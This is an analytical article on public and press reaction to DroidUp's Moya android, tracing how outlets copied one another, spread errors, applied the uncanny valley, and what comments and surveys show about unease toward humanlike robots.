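# Public reaction to DroidUp's Moya robot and the uncanny valley

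## What DroidUp unveiled and what it claimed

Moya is a walking robot with a human face, hair and warm artificial skin. The Shanghai company DroidUp unveiled it in late January 2026, and videos of it spread well beyond China in early February. Some viewers admired it, while others found it disturbing, which the press attributed to an effect called the uncanny valley. DroidUp wants Moya to work in care, teaching and public places. Its reported price is ¥1.2 million, or about $173,000.

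A humanoid robot is any robot with a roughly human body plan. An android is a humanoid robot that copies the look of a real person, including the skin, hair and face. Moya is an android, which sets it apart from many competitors. SlashGear's *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China* pointed out that makers such as Boston Dynamics tend to use visible plastic and metal. The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the likeness is almost complete, when liking drops sharply before recovering at full likeness. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed it in 1970, as 谢 (2026) noted in the Chinese newspaper article *你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗* ("Would you buy a 'cyber partner' to take home?"). Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People can easily do this with Moya, which several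 of the launch reports call "she".

### The company and its founder

DroidUp, whose Chinese name is Zhuoyide, was founded in 2021. Its founder and chief executive, Li Qingdu, is a professor at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology and had by then spent most of two decades working on walking robots. According to the trade site CNMRA, his team's Xingzhe No. 1 set a Guinness World Record in November 2015 by walking 134.03 kilometres without stopping. A later robot, Xiaobei 4.0, was 1.6 metres tall and weighed only 28 kilograms. According to the university, it used less than 100 watts while walking.

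DroidUp raised money slowly at first because the university and its research teams owned part of the technology, and investors disliked the unclear title. In 2024 the university changed its rules and let Li's team buy full rights to a patent and a proprietary technique, and within two months DroidUp had raised ¥100 million. The following April its second-generation robot came third in a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing, as USST's *Trailblazer* (2025) reported. (The university calls the robot Xingzhe No. 2, and the company calls it Walker 2 in English. "Xingzhe" is Chinese for "walker".) Li said later that the team had never aimed for a ranking and only wanted to finish the course without changing the battery.

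DroidUp made its name with light bodies that walk a long way on little power. Its work on human likeness has had less attention, but it also dates to 2021, when Li's university signed an agreement with the Shanghai Theatre Academy. That partnership led to Xue Ba 01, a robot that the academy admitted as a doctoral candidate in drama in the summer of 2025. Li told Wang (2025), in *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program*, that the team wanted a "bionic man" with natural looks, expressions and movements. Li also argued that the robot would suit performing and long companionship because it does not tire, as a human actor does after dozens of shows. Much of the later pitch for Moya repeated these points.

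Li's commercial plans were more practical. In September 2025 he told Zhang (2025), in *Safety and Scenario Adaptation Are Key to Unlocking Humanoid Robot Mass Production*, that DroidUp would build several hundred robots that year and 2,000 to 5,000 in 2026. These were DroidUp's ordinary humanoid robots, meant for guided tours, inspections, industry and healthcare. The forecast was very ambitious, since Fortune (2026) reports that just over 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, with more than 5,000 each from the two big Chinese makers, AGIBOT and Unitree. On 13 December 2025, seven weeks before Moya appeared, Li was still describing a three-year plan to sell to businesses. International Services Shanghai's *Robot valley forges alliances to fuel robotics innovation* (2025) reports that the uses he listed were tourism performances, security patrols and science education.

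### The launch and the machine

The Asia Business Daily's *165 cm, 32 kg... "Moya, It's Unsettling Because It Looks Too Human"* dates Moya's launch to 30 January 2026. DroidUp unveiled the robot at the opening of its new headquarters and showroom, according to eWeek's *China Unveils World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’ Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026). The building is in Zhangjiang Robotics Valley, a Shanghai industrial park where AgiBot, Fourier and Kepler also operate. DroidUp introduced Moya as the world's first fully biomimetic embodied intelligent robot. "Biomimetic" means that the design copies a living body, and "embodied" means that the AI perceives and acts through a body of its own.

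Moya is 1.65 metres tall and weighs about 32 kilograms, which is the height of an adult woman and perhaps half the weight. The launch model also has a woman's proportions, but the platform is modular and DroidUp can vary the robot's apparent sex and looks, according to a company spokesperson's statement in New Atlas' *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm*. Thu Thao (2026), in *China debuts world’s first biomimetic AI robot with humanlike gait*, adds that these changes do not affect the internal mechanics. Under the skin, Moya has a rib cage and soft padding that imitates fat and muscle. A camera behind the eyes lets the software follow the person in front of Moya and respond with small facial movements, which the company calls micro-expressions.

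Heating keeps Moya's skin at 32 to 36 °C. Several outlets called this body temperature, but it is closer to the temperature of human skin, which is a little below the body's core temperature of 37 °C. Li told Shanghai Eye, a local video outlet, that robots meant to be part of people's lives ought to feel warm, so that people can bond with them much as they would with something alive. The argument is that people will touch a robot that keeps them company, so a cold hand is a defect, whereas it would not matter on a robot built to carry boxes. This assumes that people will welcome warmth in a machine. The February reaction cannot show whether they will, since almost everyone who reacted had only seen Moya on a screen.

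Moya's internal frame is less certain than many accounts suggest. RoboHorizon's *DroidUp Unveils Moya* (2026) says Moya is built on the skeleton of Walker 3, DroidUp's newest ordinary humanoid robot, and other outlets repeated this. eWeek presented it only as a report, and tech360.tv's *Biomimetic AI Robot Moya Debuts, Boasts 92% Human-Like Walk* noted that DroidUp had not formally described the platform. The attribution is probably right, because a young company has little reason to develop two walking frames at once, but the published weights don't fit it well. Zhang gives Walker 3 as 1.7 metres and 38 kilograms, which is six kilograms more than Moya weighs with its skin and padding. In the same interview, Li spoke of "around 30 kilograms". Either Moya uses a lighter version of the frame or some of the figures are heavily rounded. RoboHorizon's headline also credits Moya with "marathon-tested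 guts", but the robot that ran the half-marathon was Walker 2.

### What the footage shows

Outsiders had little evidence to check these claims against. ISPR's *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm* (2026), a round-up by a society of researchers who study the sense of presence, lists the clips in circulation. The one from Shanghai Eye lasts 93 seconds and the one from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, lasts 71. They show Moya smiling, nodding, making eye contact with a person and walking. The only source for the skin temperature, the weight and the swappable parts is DroidUp, which disclosed few technical details. A viewer also cannot tell from such short videos whether Moya is responding to the person in front of it or running through a prepared sequence.

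DroidUp's most widely repeated claim was that Moya's walking posture is 92% accurate against a human's, which headlines shortened to a "92% human-like walk". TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* found it unclear how the company had measured this. Without a method, readers can learn almost nothing from the figure, which could describe joint angles, timing, or a score from software that DroidUp wrote itself. The Asia Business Daily called the movements somewhat mechanical. New Atlas found the missing 8% noticeable and compared the gait to the writer's own in high heels.

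"World's first" is even harder to test, because DroidUp defined the category itself, and a company that does so can usually be first in it. DroidUp has since said that a fully biomimetic robot must have a light, safe body, express emotion naturally, start interactions itself and follow their context. Five months after Moya's debut, the Shenzhen company UBTECH (2026) announced what it called the first full-size "ultra-bionic" humanoid robot for mass production. Both claims can be true at once, which suggests that neither rules out much.

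### Price and intended uses

Most outlets got the ¥1.2 million price and the late-2026 sale date from the South China Morning Post's video. The Asia Business Daily added that DroidUp had not officially announced a final price or a detailed schedule, so the price is best read as a starting estimate and the date as an intention. In the September interview, Li had said that a healthy price for a humanoid robot was about ¥150,000, which leaves enough profit for quality and after-sales service. Moya would cost eight times that. Li also allowed for expensive specialised models, as with cars. At Moya's price, the likely buyers are institutions.

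Accounts differ slightly on who those buyers might be. All of them mention healthcare and education, and New Atlas singles out care of the elderly. TechRadar also reported a public-service role, in which Moya could guide visitors in stations, banks, museums and malls. eWeek wrote that DroidUp was not offering Moya as a household gadget, while The Asia Business Daily listed the home among the intended settings. These jobs involve long contact with people and require little strength or speed, which is DroidUp's case for giving Moya a human face.

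### From February to December 2026

By spring the emphasis had moved towards companionship. eWeek's *China’s $170K ‘Social Companion’ Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide* (2026), published in April, presented Moya as a social companion that converses and engages people emotionally. It also wrongly dated Moya's debut to April, more than two months after the robot was unveiled.

In June DroidUp showed a revised Moya at an industry conference in Zhangjiang. The fullest account is ITBear's *全球首款完全仿生机器人Moya进化登场* (roughly, "Moya, the world's first fully biomimetic robot, evolves"). The new version weighs 30 kilograms and has more than 100 degrees of freedom (independent movements of its joints and face). Motors around the hips pull the limbs with strong cords that run across the joints like tendons. This keeps the arms and legs light, so they move more softly and do less harm in a collision. The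 skin is silicone, heated to the same 32 to 36 °C. ITBear also says that Moya watches people who approach, tilts its head to listen, and slows its speech when someone hesitates, none of which had been reported in January. The list of uses had grown to include working in high-end reception, listening patiently to teenagers, and serving as a physical body for virtual idols and game characters.

The same article says that Moya is ready for mass production, that leading customers in several industries have placed orders, and that the robot is already working in several settings. It names no customers or places and gives no numbers. The article is unsigned and reads like company publicity, so it is weak evidence of sales, though a few paid appearances or trial placements would be enough to make the claim true. DroidUp was more cautious about private homes, saying that use there was two to three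 years away.

UBTECH's rival U1 series starts at ¥119,800 for a model without a full body, rises to ¥169,800 for a full-body version, and reaches ¥880,000 to ¥990,000 for the top models. 谢 reported more than 10,000 advance orders within a week of the launch, compared with the 1,079 full-size humanoid robots UBTECH sold in all of 2025. Each order needed a deposit of only ¥3,000, and one buyer reconsidered after seeing the full price. Even so, UBTECH had a public shop page with prices and an order count, and DroidUp had offered nothing comparable for Moya.

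Li sounded more measured in August on the Chinese video podcast 赛博对话 ("Cyber Dialogue"). In the podcast's *李清都称仿生机器人现处微表情阶段，攻克情商难题是进化方向* (2026), he said that most bionic robots are still at the stage of refining the gaze and small facial expressions. To resemble a person in spirit as well as in looks, a robot must also coordinate its limbs, face and voice, and learn social tact, situational empathy and how to read context, which Li said was a long way off. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the June publicity, which described Moya's software as having already progressed from understanding people to resonating with them. The August account deserves more weight because Li knows the machine best and had good reason to praise it.

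Li remained confident about demand. He argued in 赛博对话's *李清都称人形机器人工业与情感陪伴双线并行* (2026) that factory robots have to earn back their cost, but companion robots face a looser test because the value of company is social and intangible, so they will reach users sooner. His example, in 赛博对话's *李清都指出养老陪伴机器人可补齐情感缺口* (2026), was ageing parents who long for company and grown children who have no time to give it. He responded to the worry that robots would displace people in 赛博对话's *李清都：陪伴机器人是辅助角色，治愈情绪辅助成长* (2026), saying that the robot only assists and that someone whose anxiety it has calmed is better able to look after human relationships. Li offered no data for this prediction.

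DroidUp had aimed to begin sales by the end of 2026. By early December, no buyer, delivery figure or place to see a working Moya had been made public. The only sign that anyone had bought one was still the June orders from unnamed buyers.

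## How the press came to call Moya creepy

Hardly anyone could see Moya in person, so the public learned about the robot from the press, which relied almost entirely on a company release and two short videos. No article that called Moya creepy indicates that its writer had seen the robot in person or touched it.

### From the showroom to the headlines

DroidUp wrote its release in Chinese, and at least two sites seem to have worked from separate translations. New Atlas wrote that Moya combines human aesthetics with "advanced humanoid movement". *This Robot With a Working Human Face Is Incredibly Unsettling*, Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, has "advanced humanoid sports" instead. The Chinese word *yundong* can mean either. The rest of the release was ordinary launch copy. DroidUp promised a break with the "steel image" of humanoid robots, and Tom's Guide's *Meet Moya,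 the AI that winks, smiles and walks* adds that the female version was meant to convey "elegant friendliness" and a planned male one "composed strength".

Reporters could watch Moya in two clips, one from Shanghai Eye and the other from the South China Morning Post. Shanghai Eye, part of the state-run Shanghai Media Group, had a reporter at the launch. Tangermann writes that in its clip, Moya shifts its pupils to meet the reporter's gaze. The Post was also an early source for reports of unease. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Post reported that some Chinese users marvelled at the robot's realism, while others felt uncomfortable because its movements were too similar to a human's.

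Interesting Engineering, a technology news site, then published an English article that many others followed. OODA Loop's *World's first 'biomimetic AI robot' Moya debuts with 92% human-like walking accuracy*, an entry in a news digest, summarises it and gives its headline: "China unveils world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' that smiles, winks". DroidUp's own phrase was "fully biomimetic embodied intelligent robot", which a headline writer probably shortened. "Biomimetic AI robot", still in quotation marks, soon appeared in headlines at eWeek, TechRadar and SlashGear, and TechRadar attributed it to DroidUp.

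Some articles named the outlets they drew on. Thu Thao credited Interesting Engineering, the South China Morning Post and RoboHorizon. eWeek said it got the detail about Moya's frame from Interesting Engineering, which got it from RoboHorizon. Tom's Guide credited only DroidUp and the South China Morning Post, but it defined embodied intelligence in nearly the same words as Interesting Engineering. Both headlines also mention a wink, although the Tom's Guide article doesn't describe one.

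These early reports described other people's unease, but within two or three days writers were calling Moya creepy themselves. eWeek, citing unnamed reports, called the reaction on Chinese social media "a classic case of the uncanny valley". The Asia Business Daily attributed the same view to unnamed analysts. On 4 February New Atlas reported "mixed reviews" and, in a photo caption, agreed with a commentator who had compared Moya to a living ghost. By 6 February TechRadar had "yes, it's super-creepy" in its headline, and that evening SlashGear followed with "And It's As Creepy As It Sounds".

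Several writers seem to have taken their material from one another and not from the video, judging by how they quote Li Qingdu's remark about warmth. In Tangermann's transcription, Li says that a robot should be warm, "have a temperature", and be almost like a living being. New Atlas and TechRadar both replace the middle words with dots, and both print the same slip, "people can people can connect with". Two writers are unlikely to have made that slip independently, so one probably pasted the quotation from the other, or both pasted it from a third page. SlashGear omits the same words without any dots, so its readers cannot tell that something is missing. *Chinese AI company unveils $173K ‘biometric’ robot built for human companionship*, Glaze's (2026) report for the entertainment site Dexerto, also omits them without dots, and it misspells the founder's name as "Li Quingdu". Stuff's *Meet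 Moya, the warm-skinned AI robot* has the same misspelling.

Few of the writers hid that they had not seen the robot in person. SlashGear referred to what "you can tell in the video". BGR's *This New Chinese Robot Brings The Uncanny Valley To Your Home* credited Shanghai Eye's YouTube channel, and GameRevolution's *China's $173K Humanoid Robot Is More Human Than Ever* took its picture from the same channel. In Robotic Gizmos' *Moya Biomimetic Humanoid Robot Debuts*, the writer at first thought the footage came from Veo 3 or Sora, two AI video generators.

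The only impression in this coverage from people who saw Moya in person is friendly. *254 Million Won... Skin as Warm as a Human* (2026), a Korean report from Financial News, quotes unnamed reporters on site as saying that eye contact with Moya almost gives "a sense of human connection". The reporters were presumably guests at DroidUp's own launch, so the remark deserves little weight.

### Warm skin that no writer had touched

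Writing for SlashGear, Zohaib Ahmed judges Moya before describing it, so readers already know how they should feel when the robot appears. Ahmed begins by explaining that many companies avoid making robots look human because a machine feels weirder the closer it gets to a real face and real skin. Ahmed calls this "a well-documented phenomenon" and remarks that DroidUp "apparently didn't get the memo". Researchers still argue about this hypothesis, known as the uncanny valley, but Ahmed presents it as a rule that DroidUp has broken.

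The rest of the article is mostly neutral. The word "creepy" appears only in the headline, and Ahmed describes the facial movements, the padding and the rib cage without complaint. Ahmed is harshest about the heating, which "might actually be the most unsettling of all". This is an odd choice for someone working from a video, which can't show skin temperature. Ahmed was reacting to a number in a specification and to the thought of touching the robot. Such a reaction can be sincere, but the uncanny valley, as Ahmed had defined it a few paragraphs earlier, concerns how a nearly human thing strikes someone who perceives it, and no one in the article had felt the skin.

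New Atlas drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Its writer, Bronwyn Thompson, called the heating "a clever move" that would make Moya more relatable, and pointed to studies of how people use touch to relate to others. Thompson gives no sign of having felt the skin either. The two articles differ because their writers started with different beliefs about what warmth in a machine means.

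In March, *This new warm bodied humanoid robot has people in China all excited* (Griffin, 2026) reused the opening paragraphs of New Atlas's article almost word for word. The French site Journal du Geek, which credited New Atlas, presented much the same material under a headline that calls Moya "légèrement dérangeant" (slightly disturbing). Readers of the two headlines would have formed opposite ideas of how people had reacted.

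### Too human, or not human enough

TechRadar's headline calls Moya "super-creepy", but the article soon adds that, "fortunately", anyone can tell it is a robot from the "plasticky skin, dead eyes, and slightly jerky movements". These statements are compatible because a robot can be uncanny without fooling anyone, just as people who shudder at a waxwork know it is wax. But the word "fortunately" reveals another worry, that a robot might one day pass for a person. Moya's flaws are reassuring in that respect, even if they also make it unpleasant to look at.

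TechRadar called the 92% figure generous and described Moya "gingerly shuffling around". It gave the title of most creepily realistic walk to IRON, a humanoid robot from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. IRON moves so smoothly that many people suspected it was a human in a costume, until it fell on its face at its first public demonstration on 31 January. TechRadar found IRON's walk creepy because it was so realistic, but its remarks leave unclear whether Moya seems creepy because it walks badly or despite it.

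Other outlets also disagreed about what was wrong. The Asia Business Daily called Moya unsettling "Because It Looks Too Human" in its headline. Tangermann noted that Moya's motors click as it walks, "firmly dispelling the illusion". Stuff called the walk a particular strength, then pointed out in the same passage that the gait is not quite right.

These complaints imply opposite fixes for DroidUp. If Moya disturbs people because it falls short of a human, a smoother walk and a livelier gaze should help. If it disturbs them because it comes too close, those changes would make it more disturbing, and DroidUp should give it a plainer face instead. Mori's hypothesis allows for both, at different points on the curve, but a writer who applies it has to decide where Moya falls. Tom's Guide simply stated that Moya "clearly lives in the uncanny valley".

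BGR tried hardest to explain the uncanny valley. It summarised Mori's hypothesis and listed dolls, wax statues, synthetic faces and computer-generated characters as other triggers. It then argued that viewers have "no idea why" realistic robots frighten them but "know in their core" that such robots do. This claim is very hard to test, because any oddity can be called the cause and a viewer's failure to name one counts as support. BGR quoted no frightened viewer and relied mostly on its own earlier remarks as evidence that Moya is frightening, although it did concede that the uncanny valley "isn't an exact science".

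Not every outlet focused on Moya being creepy. Glaze used the word "uncanny" only for Moya's resemblance to a real person and reported no discomfort. In *Moya Biometric Robot Has 92% Human Walking Accuracy & Body Heat*, a mostly enthusiastic article for Gadget Review, da Costa treated the 92% figure as "a measurable leap" without asking who had measured it or how. The article reports the split on Chinese social media only near the end, in a paragraph on "The Creep Factor".

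### What Fox News shares with TechRadar

Kurt Knutsson, who runs the consumer technology site CyberGuy, wrote an article about Moya for Fox News that is very similar to TechRadar's. His article is undated, but Financial News quoted it on 15 February, at least nine days after TechRadar's came out.

| Point | TechRadar | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a robot | "still easy to tell" | "you can still tell" |
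| Skin | "plasticky" | "looks plasticky" |
| Eyes | "dead" | "feel vacant" |
| Movement | "slightly jerky" | "slightly off" |
| The 92% figure | Unclear how DroidUp measured it | Unclear how DroidUp calculated it |
| The walk | Like someone after a two-hour HIIT (interval training) workout | Like someone after leg day at the gym |
| AI in general | Stepping out of the digital world into the physical one | Moving out of screens into physical proximity |
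| The home | More likely to get robot vacuums | More likely to get robot vacuums |

These points and the facts between them come in the same order in both articles. Those facts include the half-marathon, the camera behind the eyes, the price, and the list of stations, banks, museums and malls. Both articles also mention people whose jobs might be at risk and then turn immediately to robot vacuums.

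Two writers with the same press release would share many facts, but they would be much less likely to share the adjectives, an exercise joke and the robot vacuums in the same order. Fox News also uses the phrase "as creepy as it sounds", which appears in SlashGear's headline. The most plausible explanation is that the Fox article paraphrased TechRadar's and perhaps SlashGear's.

The overlap cannot prove that Fox News drew on TechRadar. The Fox article might be older than 15 February, and both could rest on a third text. No full sentence is identical, and news sites routinely rewrite one another's stories, often with less change than this, as in Griffin's near-copy of New Atlas. Even so, it isn't safe to count the dead eyes in TechRadar and the vacant eyes in Fox News as two independent observations. Fox News even wrote in a photo caption that up close Moya's eyes "look almost human".

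Financial News then wrote that experts were increasingly voicing concern, but it named only Knutsson, whom it called a technology journalist. Its version of his remarks is also stronger than the original. Knutsson had written that discomfort grows fast once the line between machines and humans blurs. In the Korean report, he warns of spreading "discomfort and fear", and his list of dangers now includes unauthorised data collection. Translation into Korean and back may explain some of the difference.

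### When unease counts as a warning

Knutsson himself argued that the reaction should worry people. Warmth, he wrote for Fox News, is one of the few clear signals that separate machines from humans, and heated skin removes that signal. He wrote that a robot that watches faces and mirrors feelings may make people forget they are dealing with a machine, and act differently. He predicted that questions about consent, surveillance and emotional manipulation will follow as such robots enter public places. He concluded that creepy reactions are "not irrational" but "early warning signs".

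The point about warmth is weak because people can feel the warmth only by touching the robot, and by then they have seen the skin and eyes that, by Knutsson's own account, give Moya away at first glance. The point about forgetting is stronger because it requires only that someone's attention lapse, not that Moya pass for human.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what makes a feeling a warning. A smoke alarm is useful because it sounds more often when there is a fire than when there is none. Likewise, unease is evidence of danger only if dangerous robots cause it more often than harmless ones do. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

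odds of danger after feeling uneasy = odds beforehand × P(unease | danger) ÷ P(unease | no danger)

If 60% of visitors feel uneasy near an android that secretly stores images of their faces, and 60% also feel uneasy near an otherwise identical android that stores nothing, visitors can't use their unease to judge whether their privacy is at risk. Feeling uneasy would double the odds that an android was storing images if only 30% of visitors felt uneasy near the harmless one.

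For surveillance, the ratio is probably close to one, because recording depends on the camera, the storage and the owner's rules, and you can't judge any of these from a near-human face. The dolls and wax statues on BGR's list provoke the same feeling without recording anyone, while a cheerful plastic robot with Moya's camera could record just as much as Moya and alarm fewer people. For manipulation, the ratio may even be below one. A robot has to win people's trust before it can exploit it, so the most manipulative robot is likely to be one that no longer seems creepy. If DroidUp improves Moya's gaze and gait, people may become less uneasy around Moya just as it gets better at influencing them.

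Unease is more informative when it responds to the feature that could do the harm. A visitor who dislikes being watched by a robot with cameras behind its eyes has noticed something true about the robot, as has one who resents being comforted by a machine whose maker profits from the attachment. One useful test is to imagine removing the danger but keeping the looks. If the visitor would relax on learning that the camera was off, the unease was about surveillance rather than the face. Time is a rougher test, since unease that fades after a few uneventful meetings was probably about unfamiliarity. But people also get used to real hazards, so this does not show that the robot is safe.

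A more modest version of the argument in Fox News is still sound. Asking what a robot records is easy, so unease can justify the question even if it is an unreliable warning. Knutsson is also right that a robot does not need a face to point someone in the right direction, and this objection to Moya's design applies whether or not anyone finds it creepy. Unease can also be a harm in itself, because a patient who is afraid of a care robot is worse off even if the robot is safe.

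Chinese regulators have since taken up some of the same subjects. According to Loupia (2026), in *La Chine veut un bouton pour couper le mode affectif des robots* ("China wants a button to switch off robots' emotional mode"), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026. It would require manufacturers to let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one click, obtain active agreement before any "intimate" physical contact, and encrypt data. Knutsson had named consent, manipulation and surveillance about ten months earlier. But these measures govern what a robot does, not how human it looks, and a humanoid robot with a metal head can also have an emotional mode. The draft therefore supports Knutsson's concerns more than his claim that people detect them by feeling creeped out.

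### The suspicion of a sexual purpose

Some of the discomfort came from the idea that Moya could be used for sex. New Atlas wrote that it was not hard to imagine people sexualising an attractive, customisable robot, but contrasted this with DroidUp's hope of using Moya in aged care. Tangermann suspected the company itself, arguing that warm skin could make it harder for DroidUp to deny that Moya was for "adult purposes". A line above the headline reads "Not Beating the Allegations", but the article cites no allegation. Early in its article, Stuff asked why, if AI robots can do housework, they should not serve "other human needs", and mentioned the sex robots it had covered before.

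DroidUp's styling of Moya invited the suspicion that the robot was meant for sex. *When AI takes on a human face*, on the French site Ma Grande Taille, describes the launch model as a slim woman with accentuated curves, make-up, long pink hair and a form-fitting jumpsuit. None of these features helps a robot guide museum visitors. Tangermann relied on Moya's heating, which is weaker evidence because it would suit a care robot equally well. DroidUp never offers Moya for sex in the statements that the press quoted.

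In April eWeek made the much more definite claim that "a separate marketing narrative from DroidUp" presented a customisable Moya as an AI "robot girlfriend", with silicone skin, human-like warmth and modular physical features. Owners could reportedly choose everything from hairstyle to body shape. eWeek gave no title, date, link or quotation that would let a reader find this marketing.

The phrase was already two months old. *Robot girlfriends are a reality as Chinese company creates $173,000 AI companion* (Fan, 2026), published on the website Supercar Blondie on 12 February, had used it in a headline and an opening line as the writer's own words. Three days earlier, Glaze had written that users could swap Moya's parts to change its build and hair. These two articles contain nearly everything that eWeek attributed to DroidUp. The phrase probably started in the press, and someone later mistook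 it for the company's own.

Unless an advertisement using the phrase turns up, "robot girlfriend" is best treated as a journalist's wording, though this is an inference. DroidUp or a reseller may have run an advertisement in Chinese that none of these outlets reproduced. eWeek's April article, which also misdated Moya's debut, is weak evidence that such an advertisement existed.

### Errors that spread with the story

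With so much copying and so little checking, mistakes were common.

| Error | Where it appeared | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| "Biometric" robot | Glaze, GameRevolution, da Costa, Fox News | "Biomimetic" |
| "Biomemetic" | Tom's Guide, Stuff | "Biomimetic" |
| Debut in late January 2025 | BGR | 30 January 2026 |
| Debut in April 2026 | eWeek | 30 January 2026 |
| Price of about $9,000 | da Costa | About $173,000 |
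| Price of 1.2 million yen | Stuff | 1.2 million yuan |
| Camera "between the eyes" | Stuff | Behind the eyes |
| "Mora" and "Maya" | TechRadar and Tom's Guide | Moya |
| "Zhuohide" | BGR | Zhuoyide |
| "Deuroideueop" | The Asia Business Daily | DroidUp, spelled out from Korean |

"Biometric" was the most damaging mistake because it is a real word with a different meaning. Biometric technology identifies people by measuring their bodies, as a fingerprint reader does. A "biometric robot" with cameras behind its eyes therefore sounds as if it was built to recognise passers-by, which DroidUp had not claimed. Glaze's article of 9 February contains the earliest dated use among these outlets. Fox News used "biometric" in its opening and the correct word further down, so its mistake was probably a slip rather than a misunderstanding.

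The $9,000 price may come from confusion over the ¥ sign, which stands for both the Chinese yuan and the Japanese yen. In early 2026, 1.2 million yen was worth roughly $8,000, close to da Costa's figure and about a twentieth of the real price. Gadget Review states that AI helps to shape its content, but that doesn't show AI caused the error. Stuff's editor-in-chief, who assured readers in the article that a real person had written it, also confused the two currencies but gave the correct price in dollars.

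Another mistake seems to have grown in stages. SlashGear accurately described soft padding below a "silicone exterior". Three days later, Glaze put the padding beneath a "silicone frame". Stuff gave Moya a "silicone skeleton", which would not hold a robot up. Stuff's article is undated, so placing it last is a guess.

Wrong dates can also make an old reaction look new. Journal du Geek's article is dated 15 July 2026, and a version with the same headline, author and summary is dated 2 October. Both publication times fall exactly 42 minutes and 40 seconds past the hour, which suggests that the site changed the date on an existing article. It most likely first ran the piece in February, because the photograph is stored in the site's February folder and the July text closely follows New Atlas's February report without mentioning the new version of Moya that DroidUp showed in June. The July page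 shows 22 comments and the October page 24, so the later date brought in almost no new discussion.

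## How widely the unease is shared

Comments under videos and articles are the most direct record of how ordinary people reacted to Moya, but there are few of them. Surveys of attitudes to robots cover far more people, though none of those discussed here included questions about Moya.

### What commenters wrote about Moya

TechRadar quoted two comments from the South China Morning Post's video. One person threatened to throw Moya off the balcony if it took two steps towards their bed. Another wrote that it "walks like a ghost" and would deter burglars and keep creepy neighbours away. Both comments are jokes, and the second is partly favourable. Some viewers evidently enjoyed calling Moya frightening and may not have been frightened by it.

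New Atlas had nine comments under its own article, few enough to sort by hand.

| Theme | Number | What the commenters wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3 | Two noticed a squint, and another joked that Moya could hold eye contact with two people at once |
| Cost | 1 | The price would pay three teachers for a year |
| Software | 1 | Moya's AI would be forgetful and act as if it were on mushrooms |
| Other uses | 1 | "Mmmm....", after quoting the words "other commercial uses" |
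| Affection | 1 | "I'm in love with the robot" |
| The industry | 1 | Humanlike robots have a long way to go |
| Unbothered | 1 | "Not that odd" |

A third of the comments are about the eyes, and one of those also complains about "pasty skin color". No one expresses fear or mentions the uncanny valley, although the article had reported that most reactions elsewhere were "uncanny valley" remarks. The closest anyone comes to worry is the joke about mushrooms, which concerns the software and not the face. Complaining about a squint is also much narrower than complaining that the robot looks too human, and DroidUp could presumably correct the squint by adjusting the eyeballs.

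The nine New Atlas comments are weak evidence of how widely readers share the unease. The commenters chose to comment and could read one another, so earlier jokes about the eyes may have influenced later ones. Even a random sample of nine would be too small. If 28% of readers were afraid of Moya, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of them (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

People with strong feelings are also more likely to post. If one viewer in ten finds Moya disturbing, and those viewers are ten times as likely to comment as everyone else, they will write more than half of the comments. A reporter who then picks the most quotable comments makes the sample even less representative of viewers.

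The Chinese reaction is known mainly at second hand, from the Post's account, which The Asia Business Daily relayed, and from unnamed reports that eWeek cited in February. Neither source shows how many posts on Weibo or Bilibili, two of China's big social platforms, it was based on. The comments on the Post's video aren't reliable evidence of the Chinese reaction either, because the newspaper publishes in English and its viewers could be anywhere. By April, eWeek was writing in a headline that Moya drew "awe, unease worldwide". Some people in many countries probably did feel one or the other, but the headline doesn't indicate what proportion felt each.

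### What the surveys asked

The largest of the surveys is the Robot Generation study, which the research firm Vitreous World carried out in October and November 2025 for Hexagon, a measurement technology company. It covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children aged 8 to 18 in the US, the UK, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, China, Brazil and India. The fieldwork ended about two months before DroidUp unveiled Moya.

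In Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 28% of respondents preferred machine-like robots and 22% preferred human-like ones. The sample is large enough that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But half of the respondents expressed neither preference, and the release omits the exact question and the other possible answers. They may have had no preference, or wanted something in between. "Human-like" could also describe either a metal figure with two arms or an android with hair and make-up.

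Hexagon took the result to mean that people come to trust robots through function, not appearance. This is an odd conclusion from a question about appearance, especially since half of the respondents expressed a preference. Hexagon also has a commercial interest in the broader message that robots belong in industry, where its chief technology officer said the company's products already operate.

British respondents were less likely than respondents overall to prefer human-like robots. CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving* reports that 14% preferred them, while 27% preferred machine-like robots, about the same share as overall.

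The results on care are more awkward for DroidUp. Hexagon asked whether people would prefer a human or a robot for particular tasks. Among adults, 68% chose a robot for heavy lifting, but 12% chose one for looking after the sick, the elderly or children, and 71% wanted a human for that work. Children were slightly more open to a robot carer, at 16%, and British adults less so, at 5%.

Few people would choose a robot over a human carer, but many might still accept one. According to Compare the Cloud's *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible*, 59% of people in the same study accepted robots in elder care, and 31% were comfortable with robots as companions for children. These figures need some caution, because neither of Hexagon's releases contains them and the article wrongly describes all 18,000 respondents as adults. Still, they are compatible with the 12%. A resident of a short-staffed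 care home may have to choose between a robot and no company at all, a choice Hexagon's question didn't offer. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist whom Hexagon quoted, made a similar point about wording, saying that most people say no to being cared for by a robot but yes to technology that helps them stay independent at home for longer.

Hexagon also measured robot anxiety, which *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports as the share of adults who chose the statement "I feel worried (something might go wrong)". It ranged from 29% in South Korea to 52% in the UK. When the survey asked about robots at work, the most common concern was hacking or misuse (51%), followed by physical malfunction and job losses (both 41%). Someone can have all these worries about a robot arm with no face, so the anxiety figures don't measure how many people find a humanlike face creepy.

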